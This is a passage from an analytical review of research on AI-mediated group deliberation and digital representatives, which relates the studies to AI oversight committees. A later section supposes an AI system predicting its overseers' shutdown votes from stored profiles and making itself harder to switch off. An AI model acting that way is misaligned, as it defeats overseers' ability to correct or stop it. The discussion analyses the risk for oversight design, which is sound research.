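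To test whether participants were reacting to each other's views rather than to the mediation, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who read and rated each other's opinions but never saw a group statement. Agreement in these groups did not change. However, these groups also skipped the phase in which members criticise a draft, so the missing statement may not be the only reason for the different result. The test also provides little evidence about how the machine compares with an ordinary conversation, in which people can argue back.

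Human mediators seem to have had much the same effect. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found similar convergence in the rounds in which members preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's. This suggests that working through a mediator matters more than whether the mediator is a machine. The groups with human mediators had no critique phase, so convergence probably doesn't depend on one.

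Participants who strongly endorsed the final statement tended to end up closer to the rest of their group's original views. Tessler and colleagues infer that a good statement of common ground helps people shift their perspective. People may also have endorsed a statement because their views were already moving towards it.

Participants reported less change than the index might suggest. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of cases and had not changed in 60%. Yet in two-thirds of cases they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the better expression of their current view. So in at least a quarter of cases, participants reported no change of view but still preferred the group statement. Some of the apparent persuasion may therefore be a preference for better writing.

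### The pull of the majority

The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Participants' ratings also shifted towards the majority's side on average. This happened even though the revised statements gave minorities somewhat more weight than their share of the group.

Tessler and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the share of majority-favouring statements a group saw and how far its opinions moved towards the majority. They conclude that the content of the statements changed people's opinions, rather than repeated exposure to one side.

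A drift towards the majority could be the groupthink that ARCHES warns about. But if members form their views independently and are right more often than not, the majority is usually more accurate than any one member, and moving towards it is sensible. Researchers need questions with known answers to tell the two apart, and these experiments did not include any.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

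Tessler and colleagues also tested the machine on a group more representative than their crowdsourced participants. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit experienced in running citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online in small groups for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions.

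The agreement index rose here too. Because all the groups had the same questions, the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this for five of the nine questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after | Evidence for a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | Strong |
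| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Marginal |

Opinions on Brexit did not change. Opposition to universal free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. There was no clear shift on the retirement age or the value of the internet either. The analysis was exploratory, and testing nine questions at the usual 5% threshold would be expected to produce a false positive in roughly every second assembly. I therefore put much more weight on the results for prisons and asylum than on the other three.

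Tessler and colleagues suggest that deliberation helped shared perspectives emerge, much as Habermas proposed. But no group in the assembly discussed these questions without the machine, so it is hard to know what caused the shifts. Spending an hour thinking about prisons might be enough to change someone's mind about them. Four of the five shifts were in a direction most people in Britain would call left-wing, which raises the question of whether the language model had a left-wing bias.

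### Whether an AI mediator can steer a group

Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine's statements steered participants' opinions. For each group and question, they used the embedding method from their analysis of minority influence to calculate what fraction of the statements fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. This fraction did not reliably predict how many people moved towards agreeing. The estimated effect was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, which is compatible with no effect or with one about twice as large as the estimate. This is weak evidence against steering, and it covers only steering in which the statements as a whole lean towards one side.

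Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, found a less obvious kind of effect. The researchers, also at Google DeepMind, had 879 people in groups of three decide how to divide a total of $7,200 in real money between charities. In each round, a group discussed three charities for five minutes in a text chat, and members then proposed their own splits. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final donation. One of the two studies compared chats without a facilitator to chats with one of two facilitators built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One mostly summarised the discussion, while the other looked for problems such as premature agreement and tried to correct them.

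Neither facilitator significantly improved consensus, but there was little room for improvement because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. The facilitators changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The larger shift is about a sixth of the 33 points each of the three charities would receive in an equal split.

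Nobody had told the facilitators to disfavour this charity. After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues think the main mechanism was repetition. A participant would suggest an unusual split, the facilitator would restate it in a summary, and the other participants would anchor on that number. Allocations shifted most for the charities on which people's splits varied most. If this generalises, a facilitator has the most influence over a committee when its members are most divided. The analysis of steering was exploratory and needs repeating. However, correcting for the number of charities and facilitators would not remove the main result.

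The 2024 bias test would probably have missed this, because a summary can repeat an outlying proposal without leaning towards either side overall. Noticing the effect requires running the same discussion with and without the facilitator.

Participants were also poor judges of how facilitation affected their discussions. They preferred the facilitated discussions, often because they felt that everyone had been heard, but messages were no more evenly spread among members than before. They also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where facilitators shifted the outcome. This weakens one piece of evidence for the Habermas Machine, the report in Tessler and colleagues' 2026 essay that its participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. That is reassuring about how the process felt, but people may not notice when a summary influences them.

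Deliberate steering is a more familiar danger. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), voters who discussed a policy issue one-on-one with a language model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's own measured position. Conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side account for this effect. They shifted attitudes by over 10 points more than conversations without such an instruction. The experiment tested individuals rather than groups, but it suggests that rival overseers should care a lot about who writes a shared mediator's instructions.

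Mediators can also steer opinions by leaving out some views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from people in the US, 300 on each of ten questions, and had several language models summarise them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. The Habermas Machine treated minorities more fairly in groups of five, but it had special training and far fewer opinions to fit in. The two findings are therefore compatible, but the Habermas Machine's fairness in small groups may not carry over to large ones.

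An AI system may not need to be a mediator to have this kind of influence. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), the agents were ordinary members of the group. The proportion of agents affected both the strength and the content of the consensus, but adding agents did not always strengthen the same effect. With some mixtures, groups converged strongly on expressions that were more abstract, less informative and less grounded in human experience. An outsider might not be able to tell such a consensus from one that people had reached by themselves.

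Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a way to make steering easier to detect. The system would link each clause of a group statement to the contributions it seems to come from, then remove a contribution and regenerate the clause to test whether that contribution affected it. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresents them and ask for alternatives. Zaghouani offers this as a design to test and reports no experiments. This design would help people find a sentence that wasn't based on any participant's contribution, but it might not help with the charity problem, where the repeated proposal did come from a participant.

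### Agreement is not accuracy

Even a mediator that never steers anyone could fail at Direction 23. Suppose five overseers have to decide whether an AI system is safe to deploy. Three think it is, and the other two have noticed a serious flaw. If the two give in, the agreement index rises from 20 to 100, and the whole group wrongly agrees that the system is safe. If they instead convince one colleague, the majority is right, but the index stays at 20.

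The questions in the 2024 experiments make it hard to study accuracy. Whether to privatise the National Health Service depends partly on what privatisation would do to costs and waiting times, and partly on what people think a health service is for. Participants gave one rating for the whole question, so there is no way to tell whether they had come to agree about the facts, the values or neither. The machine could not check facts, and the assembly left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually include.

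Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this. They reply that other democratic processes also depend on what citizens bring to them, and that anyone using the machine in the real world should make it part of a larger process with a balanced set of participants. That process could include experts, provided that their testimony did not settle the outcome in advance. This is a fair defence of the machine as one part of a process, but the other parts would have to do what Direction 23 calls for.

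A *hidden profile* task is a standard psychological test of whether a group can pool its knowledge. Together, the members have enough facts to identify the best option, but each member's own facts are incomplete or favor a different option. The group can find the right answer only if members share what they alone know and the group takes it seriously. Two recent experiments gave hidden profile tasks to groups with AI facilitators and got different results.

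In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event. Each city's score was its number of good facts minus its number of bad facts. Across all thirty facts, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2, but every member's information sheet made the runner-up look best. Some groups had no help, some saw a message encouraging them to share information, some had a human facilitator with no professional training, and some had a facilitator running on GPT-4o. Neither kind of facilitator had any facts about the cities.

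Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more facts than groups without help, and every member contributed something new in 61% of them, compared with 39% of groups without help. Yet only 23% of the AI-facilitated groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without help and 30% of those with a human facilitator, though these differences in choosing the best city were not statistically significant. With 70 groups in each of these conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one.

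The groups' main problem was how they used the facts their members mentioned. Getting a fact into the conversation is apparently much easier than getting people to change their minds because of it. If each group had added up the good and bad points its members mentioned, 63% of those with the AI facilitator would have chosen the best city. Groups' choices also followed information about the runner-up, which everyone had favoured from the start, more closely than information about the best city.

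*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reported better results. In its experiment, 138 groups of three chose between candidates for a faculty job. After each message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, GPT-5 wrote a message of that kind. One version sent it to the whole group, and the other sent it privately to one member. GPT-5 was not given the candidates' qualities. In each version, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) got the right answer, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without help.

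I think this is the best evidence so far that an AI facilitator can help a group find the truth, but some of the gain could come from winning over a last dissenter in groups that already had a correct majority. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high in the facilitated groups. This explanation is more plausible because the groups with private facilitators did just as well without revealing significantly more private information about the best candidate. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages helped members act on the information they already had.

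The two experiments may have had different results because of their facilitators. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model that chose when to speak and could play devil's advocate, while Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator spoke every 90 seconds, encouraging people to share and keeping track of pros and cons. But the tasks also differed. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, group members choosing a city all started with the same wrong favourite. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, members choosing a job candidate had information that pointed in different directions, so they had no shared mistake to overcome. Córdova and colleagues mention that starting everyone with the same wrong favourite would make their task harder. That harder version matters more for overseers, since groupthink is most dangerous when everyone begins with the same false belief.

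Both experiments partly resemble the situation in Direction 23, where a moderator between two AI developers may not know who is right and neither developer may want to share its secrets. Córdova and colleagues' facilitator helped without seeing anyone's information sheet. However, their participants each earned a bonus if the whole group chose correctly, which gave them good reason to share what they knew. Rival developers might do better by withholding information, and neither experiment tested a facilitator with people who had a reason to do so.

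### Supplying better information

In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues say that the original design deliberately set aside the quality of information, and suggest several ways to bring it back. An AI system could answer questions from a balanced set of documents that people had vetted, or search the web. It could talk to participants individually before the group meets, to help them learn about the topic, test their assumptions and put their views into words. Participants could also challenge each other's factual claims in a side discussion modelled on Community Notes, the feature on X that lets users add context to posts. The AI would help them find sources, and a vote-counting method like the Habermas Machine's would determine which notes had broad enough support to show everyone.

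These proposals would bring the machine much closer to Direction 23, but they would replace some difficulties with others. Rival overseers would have to agree on who vets the documents. Choosing factual notes by their support also treats agreement as a sign of truth. This is reasonable when people from opposing sides independently accept a correction, but not when they share a blind spot. The essay itself warns that an assistant could silence minority views in the name of quality, and that one-on-one coaching adds a risk of manipulation because it builds rapport.

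Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested something close to the coaching idea. They recruited 1,173 people in the US, in 391 groups of three, to discuss policies such as work requirements for Medicaid. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing by themselves or watched an unrelated video. The researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral and not to press anyone to change their mind.

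Discussions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on quality after the chatbot than after either the video or the writing exercise. The measure gives higher scores to discussions in which participants give reasons, respect counterarguments and try to build consensus. The benefit was clearest in groups whose members disagreed. The same language model acted as the chatbot and scored the discussions, so participants might have picked up habits that it scores highly, although the researchers checked its scores against another model and a sample of human judgements.

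The chatbot also affected when people changed their opinions. Those who used it tended to do so before the discussion, whereas the others did so afterwards. The chatbot users may have been thinking for themselves, as Li and colleagues intended, or the supposedly neutral chatbot may have influenced them. The experiment can't easily distinguish between these explanations. It also measured the quality of discussion on policy questions, so, like the agreement index, it can't show whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

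### Whether consensus is the right aim

Some critics think that measuring agreement is a mistake even when no facts are at stake. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), Volpe questions what kind of agreement a consensus-generating machine produces, whom that agreement morally includes and what sort of rationality it assumes. According to Zaghouani, Volpe also argues that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, after whom it is named. On this reading, Habermas did not want deliberation organised around reaching a consensus. People who argue in good faith have to suppose that agreement is possible, but they can have a good discussion without reaching it.

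Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine gives humans a secondary role, in which they never argue with each other. The machine looks for the statement that best fits people's existing preferences, whereas many theorists of democracy think the point of deliberation is to form preferences through argument. The 2024 experiments partly answer this objection, since participants' opinions did change. But they changed in response to a text, and no one had to defend a position to someone who disagreed with it.

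Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, make a more political objection. They discuss the machine alongside the European Union's citizens' panels, where they think organisers neutralised political conflict. They worry that treating disagreement as a technical problem hides people's opposing interests. This applies at least as much to AI developers and governments as to citizens, since a well-written statement will not remove a conflict over who controls a powerful system.

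In CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, technology ethics researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra adds the practical complaint that the 2024 experiments measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to trust, respect or understand each other. Sætra thinks much of this develops through the friction of talking to opponents, and that people may examine a statement less critically if they think a machine is neutral. For overseers who must keep working together for years, trust could matter more than the wording of any one statement. Li and colleagues' results suggest that AI need not hinder that trust. People who had used their chatbot reported more empathy for those who disagreed with them, and then talked to each other directly.

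Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can describe a range of opinions rather than a single view, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. They call this a form of "settled disagreement". The 2026 essay adds that common ground could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would give a later vote or negotiation a clear agenda.

I find this answer convincing about what the machine could do, but less convincing about what happened. Participants' own positions converged, which they would have had no reason to do if participants had only been recording their disagreements. The essay itself describes the statements in the 2024 experiments as expressions of shared values, in the form "We believe ABC".

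For Direction 23, the version that records disagreement would be more useful. For example, a statement might record that two developers agree that a system has passed its safety tests but disagree about whether those tests would catch a system that behaves well only while people are watching. The developers would then know what to investigate next, even though they would be as far apart as before. But a machine trained to win endorsement might well produce a more general sentence about the importance of safety that both developers could happily sign.

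## Language models that stand in for absent group members

The Habermas Machine still needs its participants to write opinions and criticise drafts themselves. A *digital representative* is a language model that does some or all of this in place of a particular person. Overseers might want one because a powerful AI system will often need an answer when the overseers are asleep or busy. This is close to the committee model that Direction 22 called for.

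### What makes a representative faithful

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to define when a language model represents someone well. The work comes from Google DeepMind and first appeared at a workshop in 2023. Several of the researchers also worked on the Habermas Machine.

The definition starts with a *decision mechanism*, τ, which takes what the members say and produces the next stage of the discussion, such as a new draft. The last stage is the outcome, ω. Each member has a pattern of behaviour, meaning the probability of each thing they might say in each situation. Call the real members' patterns π, and call the same set π′ once models have replaced one or more of the people. Q(ω) is how much an outcome is worth to each member. The replacement is faithful when

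E[Q(ω) | π′, τ] = E[Q(ω) | π, τ]

where E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. In other words, swapping the person for the model should leave everyone as well off, on average, as they would have been anyway. Jarrett and colleagues measure a representative by the largest gap between the two sides across a chosen set of mechanisms and value functions, so a perfect representative scores zero.

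Requiring the model to copy the person's words is too strict, because a model can represent someone perfectly in different words. Suppose a committee member wants an independent audit before an AI system goes live. A plan with the audit is worth 8 to this member and a plan without it is worth 2. A mediator goes through three drafts and keeps the audit only if the member asks for it every time. The member always does, so their expected value is 8. A stand-in that always asks for the audit, but never in the member's words, also gets the member 8, even though it fails every test of copying.

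If a stand-in writes exactly what the member would have written nine times out of ten, and otherwise leaves out the audit, the audit stays in all three drafts only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the expected value drops to about 6.4. Checking single replies is too weak a test, because the stand-in would look excellent on it even though small errors build up over the discussion. With only one draft, the same stand-in would have scored 7.4, so how faithfully it represents the member depends partly on the mechanism.

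Jarrett and colleagues prove that a model that copies a person perfectly in every situation also passes the outcome test, and so is a faithful representative. They also prove that other faithful representatives exist whenever part of what people say, such as their style, doesn't affect the value of the outcome.

### Writing other people's critiques

The experiment tested only whether models could write the critiques that participants had made of the first draft, and it kept the participants' own opinions. Jarrett and colleagues took 1,662 discussions from the Habermas Machine's data, involving 2,290 people in the UK, and used them to train versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each prompt contained the question, the person's opinion on it, the draft, and the same person's opinions and critiques on other questions. Training made the person's real critique more probable.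 The researchers kept back 330 discussions for testing, which shared no participants or questions with the training set.

A person's past opinions and critiques were the most useful extra information. Adding demographic details made almost no difference, and demographics alone were much less useful. This is encouraging because it suggests that the models were not simply guessing from someone's age and voting record.

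The baselines were the same models without the extra training. In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The trained 30-billion-parameter model made the same point in different words. The trained 1-billion-parameter model only agreed with the draft, and the 1-billion-parameter baseline wrote about a revenue figure the participant had never mentioned.

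Jarrett and colleagues then had the mediator revise its draft using either the participants' real critiques or critiques the models wrote in their place. Another model estimated how much the replaced participants would agree with each result. Untrained representatives lowered this estimate significantly, while trained ones lowered it little or not at all, even when they replaced the whole group. A larger Google model, PaLM 2, also scored the revised statements. When representatives replaced everyone, the weakest model fell 30% short of the best possible score, and the trained 30-billion-parameter model did notably better. When they replaced only one person, the weakest model fell 13% short, and the choice of model hardly mattered.

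Jarrett and colleagues attribute the second result to the mediator, which tends to disregard critiques that differ from the rest. This makes the result less reassuring. A representative can pass the outcome test because the person's own critique would have been disregarded anyway. If an overseer noticed a danger that the others missed, the mediator would tend to disregard that critique too.

No participant judged whether a model had represented them properly, a limitation Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge. They intend the representatives for simulations, such as testing a decision procedure before using it on people, and not as substitutes for people who are accountable for a decision.

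The models also had the advantage of reading each person's opinion on the question at hand. Knowing a great deal about someone in general seems to be a poor substitute for that. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's responses in 19 new studies. The average correlation between the predictions and the real responses was only 0.20. Accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for a model that had only 14 demographic facts and 62.9% for random answers. The comparison with Jarrett and colleagues is loose, because Peng and colleagues used prompts rather than further training.

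### Habermolt

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a memory, a free-text document about the user's views that it uses in every deliberation. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open deliberations, joins those it judges it can handle, and writes a short opinion based on the memory. If a user instead sends the agent to a particular deliberation, it first interviews them about the topic.

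The agents also do the mediator's job. Each can propose a group statement after reading all the opinions, and each ranks all the proposals. The Schulze method then determines the winner. There are no rounds, so the winner can change whenever someone joins or edits something. When a new statement arrives, the site places it in the middle of each agent's ranking until that agent ranks it.

By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. To check whether the agents expressed their users' individual views, Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means that two texts have the same numerical representation. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from memory and 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with "Technical safety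 governance is". Longer memories did not make the opinions more distinctive, and opinions from agents that users ran on other software were just as similar.

Low and colleagues suspect that the similarity came from the model's own default view. This seems likely, although only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who make the effort to be interviewed may already have more unusual opinions. The similarity is also not necessarily an error, since users of such a site could actually agree about many things.

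The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the participants, as a win rate against a plain summary, and how actionable it was on a scale from 1 to 5. These four methods show the pattern, with GPT-5.4 mini's score first and Claude Haiku 4.5's second:

| Method | Win rate for representing participants | Actionability |
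|---|---|---|
| Plain summary by one model | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Habermolt's own process | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same rankings, counted by the Bradley–Terry model | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness and actionability trade off. A statement that names who must do what by when will lose some supporters, while one that keeps everyone's support tends to be vague. The size of the trade-off differs by judge. GPT rated the specific statement far less representative than Habermolt's, whereas Claude rated it only slightly less representative and nearly twice as actionable. The users themselves would have to settle this. The trade-off matters for overseers because a vague instruction leaves an AI system to interpret what they meant.

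Habermolt guards against misrepresentation mainly by letting users correct anything their agent writes. A weekly email shows them the contribution that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. Yet of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Those who did often toned down a claim, for instance by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a position that the agent had left out or asked for simpler language. A correction usually changed the agent's memory, and so its future opinions, but similar mistakes in past deliberations remained unless the user found and fixed each one. The site also cannot distinguish a correction of the agent's mistake from a change in the user's own opinion.

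Users may have revised little because they were satisfied, but satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that represented their preferences about household energy. Most participants came to feel their agent represented them well, and some thought it expressed their preferences better than they could. When Fell gave people and agents the same new scenarios separately, their answers matched only some of the time, and the agents were more decisive and more alike than the people. Fell argues that helping to build an agent can itself make people trust it too much. A study of 12 people can only suggest this, but the possibility is worrying for a system that relies on users to notice mistakes.

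### How much members reveal, and how hard their agents push

A representative can also be unfaithful because its owner did not tell it enough. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse this as a game between two people. Each has a preference θ, a number on a line, and chooses how much to reveal, α, from 0 to 1. The representative then expresses, on average,

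λ(α)θ + [1 − λ(α)]μ

where μ is the model's default view and λ is the weight it gives to the person's real preference. The more someone reveals, the larger λ becomes. The group decision is the average of what the two representatives express. Each person wants it close to their own preference but pays a cost for revealing more, in effort or privacy.

In equilibrium, where neither person can do better by changing only their own choice, nobody reveals everything. This follows largely from Chen and colleagues' assumption that full disclosure takes infinite effort. The more interesting result is that two people who differ from the default in opposite directions compete and reveal more, while two who differ from it in the same direction can each save effort by relying on the other to pull the decision away from the default.

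Suppose the model's default position is 0 and each representative weighs that default and its owner's preference equally. Two people who prefer 2 and 4 would decide on 3 themselves, but their representatives would settle on 1.5. If the two people prefer −3 and 3, the errors cancel and the decision is 0 either way. So the views most at risk of being underweighted are those that the whole committee shares but the model does not. If every overseer is more cautious than the model's default, each may leave it to the others to say so, and the representatives' decision will then be less cautious than the overseers want.

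Even a well-informed agent can give its owner too much or too little influence. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 simulated deliberations in which agents divided a budget between AI safety priorities. The final budget came closer to a person's preferences when their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, gave numbers or spoke later. How close it came also depended on the underlying model. Few owners are likely to complain about an agent that wins more than they would have won themselves, but such an agent is also unfaithful by Jarrett and colleagues' definition.

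Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also tried the method with 746 people in the US. On average, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined a discussion themselves, 6.9 when they sent an agent, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy. They also changed their own budgets slightly more when they took part directly. The others in the discussion were always AI agents, so the study did not compare sending an agent with holding a meeting of people.

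### The longer meeting, the departing member and caution about risk

Jarrett and colleagues come closest to predicting what a committee would decide in a much longer meeting, but their representatives react to one draft and never hear another member's argument. In a longer meeting, people would change their minds. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) sets this problem aside by assuming that preferences stay the same. Its stand-ins learn from a voter's past choices and keep a series of votes fair when people miss some of them.

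Current language models simulate group discussion badly. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built agents from the survey answers of 498 people in a 2017 South Korean poll about two nuclear reactors. The poll's panel studied and discussed the issue between surveys. The agents did not match the panel's opening opinions or how those opinions changed.

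In Jang and colleagues' other simulations, between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides over three rounds. For five of the six models tested, groups ended up in nearly the same place when each agent could see only its own earlier messages, which suggests that persuasion had little effect on the outcome. On most questions, it also made little difference whether a group started out all in favour, all against or evenly split. Simulations that depend so little on members' starting positions or what they tell each other are not much use for forecasting what a particular committee will decide.

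The errors also vary by model. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, compared five models with 526 American voters who took part in a deliberative event in 2019. The voters became slightly less hostile to the opposing party. GPT-5.1's imitations became more hostile, three other models exaggerated the drop in hostility by a factor of five to seven, and the fifth model's imitations barely changed. The models had only demographic facts and a briefing to work from, while the real voters also met and talked. Newer models with richer profiles could do better, though Jang and colleagues still found large errors with more recent models.

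None of these studies tested whether a model can predict a member's departure. Jarrett and colleagues' framework could easily include departures by making "I am leaving" one of the things a member can say and a split committee one of the outcomes. But the experiments provide no data on departures, because participants had no rival project to leave for. Agents may also be too agreeable to warn that a member might leave. When Anthis and colleagues had agents draft policies in open-ended discussions, all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to dividing a budget partly to get some lasting disagreement.

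*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence about caution. It compared pairs of agents with 764 people in a game where going further brought larger rewards and a higher chance of attack by a predator. Players first chose alone, then in pairs whose joint position was halfway between their two choices. Both people and agents moved towards their partners, but the bolder partner moved more in human pairs, while the more cautious partner moved more in agent pairs. The agents all ran on one fairly old model, Llama 3.3, and did not imitate particular people, so the result may not generalise. If it did, a simulated committee would take more risk than the real one, which is the opposite of what Critch and Krueger hoped for.

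### A private meeting that the system can predict

Better models of committees would make Direction 21, private discussion among overseers, harder to achieve. Critch and Krueger compare such discussion to a performance review, in which colleagues speak more freely if the employee will not find out who said what. Similarly, an overseer may hesitate to propose shutting down a system if the proposal could fail and the system could then make itself harder to switch off.

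Locked rooms and encryption can stop the system from listening, but it has less need to listen if it has an accurate model of the members. Suppose shutdown requires three of five votes, and the members' profiles indicate that three would vote for it after a certain kind of test failure. A system with access to the profiles and the test result could predict the vote before anyone called a meeting.

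Critch and Krueger propose a second line of defence in case private discussions leak. The designers would require the system to behave as if it had never seen them, much as a fair lending algorithm must not treat applicants differently because of their race. In symbols, for any private discussion d,

P(action | instructions, d) = P(action | instructions)

They warn that this safeguard could hide leaks, because nobody would see the system acting on what it had learned. If the safeguard later failed, the system would have a large store of private information to use.

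The rule also does not cover predictions, since a system can predict what members would say from their profiles without seeing d. Extending the rule to predictions would require the system to ignore any forecast of the members' deliberations, and such forecasts are the purpose of Direction 22. Critch and Krueger describe the two directions as opposite in spirit and leave open how to pursue both.

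One compromise would be to let the system predict its overseers' decisions about its ordinary work but not about its own shutdown, though the same information helps with both predictions. To be as cautious as its overseers would like, a system needs to know which risks they find unacceptable, which is also a good guide to when they would switch it off.

A stored profile, such as Habermolt's memory, makes the problem permanent because it is available at every future meeting. Fell sensibly kept similar profiles out of model training, made participants hard to identify and refused to share the data. These precautions protect people from outsiders, but overseers may need protection from the model that reads the profile.

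They could keep the profiles on a separate, weaker system that reports only what the committee would decide. But the main system could still learn a lot about the profiles by querying that system with enough hypothetical questions. Critch and Krueger suggest concealing how much influence a new member has by adapting *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. This works best with large groups. In a committee of five, enough noise to hide one person's vote could easily change the decision.

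Overseers who understand this have a good reason to tell their representatives less. Loss of privacy is one of the drawbacks of disclosure in Chen and colleagues' model, and an overseer with serious doubts about the system has the most to lose by recording them. If that overseer withheld those doubts, the representative would express more trust in the system than the overseer has, and could support keeping it running in the overseer's absence. The committee could require members to vote on a shutdown in person, but the profiles would still help the system predict their votes.

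## Simulations of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee

The Federal Open Market Committee sets the main interest rate in the United States. Its twelve voting members are seven governors of the Federal Reserve and five presidents of its regional banks, and it holds eight scheduled meetings a year. Members give speeches, their votes are public, and the Federal Reserve releases full transcripts of the meetings after five years. Few committees leave so much evidence of how they decide, and several groups of researchers have tried to simulate this one with language models. These simulations are the most literal version of Direction 22, on modelling how a committee deliberates.

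### From the 2020 recipe to language models

Critch and Krueger proposed treating the committee's members as the interacting agents in an existing AI model, fitting that model's parameters to the committee's past actions, and using the fitted model to predict what the committee will do next.

The first step is to decide how much the members' goals differ. If they want almost the same thing, a model of agents coordinating on a shared goal might be enough. If their goals differ, the model has to represent a negotiation, and ARCHES found little existing work on spoken negotiation between more than two agents. The rate committee falls between these two cases. All its members have to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, but *hawks* worry more about inflation and tend to want higher rates, while *doves* worry more about jobs and tend to want lower ones. The simulations mostly give every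 agent the same mandate but a different temperament.

Language models fill the gap that ARCHES found, since they can argue in groups of any size. They also change the second step. Instead of fitting parameters, researchers now mostly describe each member in a prompt and hope that the model fills in the rest.

### Three simulated committees

*MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) simulated the committee's eight meetings of 2018 with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Five agents played real voting members, with personalities based on the members' past speeches and transcripts, and two more played an economist and a lawyer. The agents read the Beige Book, a public survey of regional business conditions, and an internal analysis by Federal Reserve staff. The economist then presented options to raise, cut or hold the interest rate. Each member formed a private view, presented it and spoke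 three times in a debate. The members voted after hearing from the lawyer.

Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, used seven agents (two hawks, two doves and three neutrals) instead of imitating particular people. One hawk and one dove were more extreme than the other. The agents received Beige Book summaries, three months of inflation and unemployment figures, and the last two rate decisions. They saw each other's answers and revised their own for up to ten rounds, stopping early if they all agreed. If they never all agreed, the most common answer became the decision.

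Their theory treats each agent's belief, θ, as a hidden variable:

P(answer | data, others' answers) = Σ P(answer | θ) × P(θ | data, others' answers)

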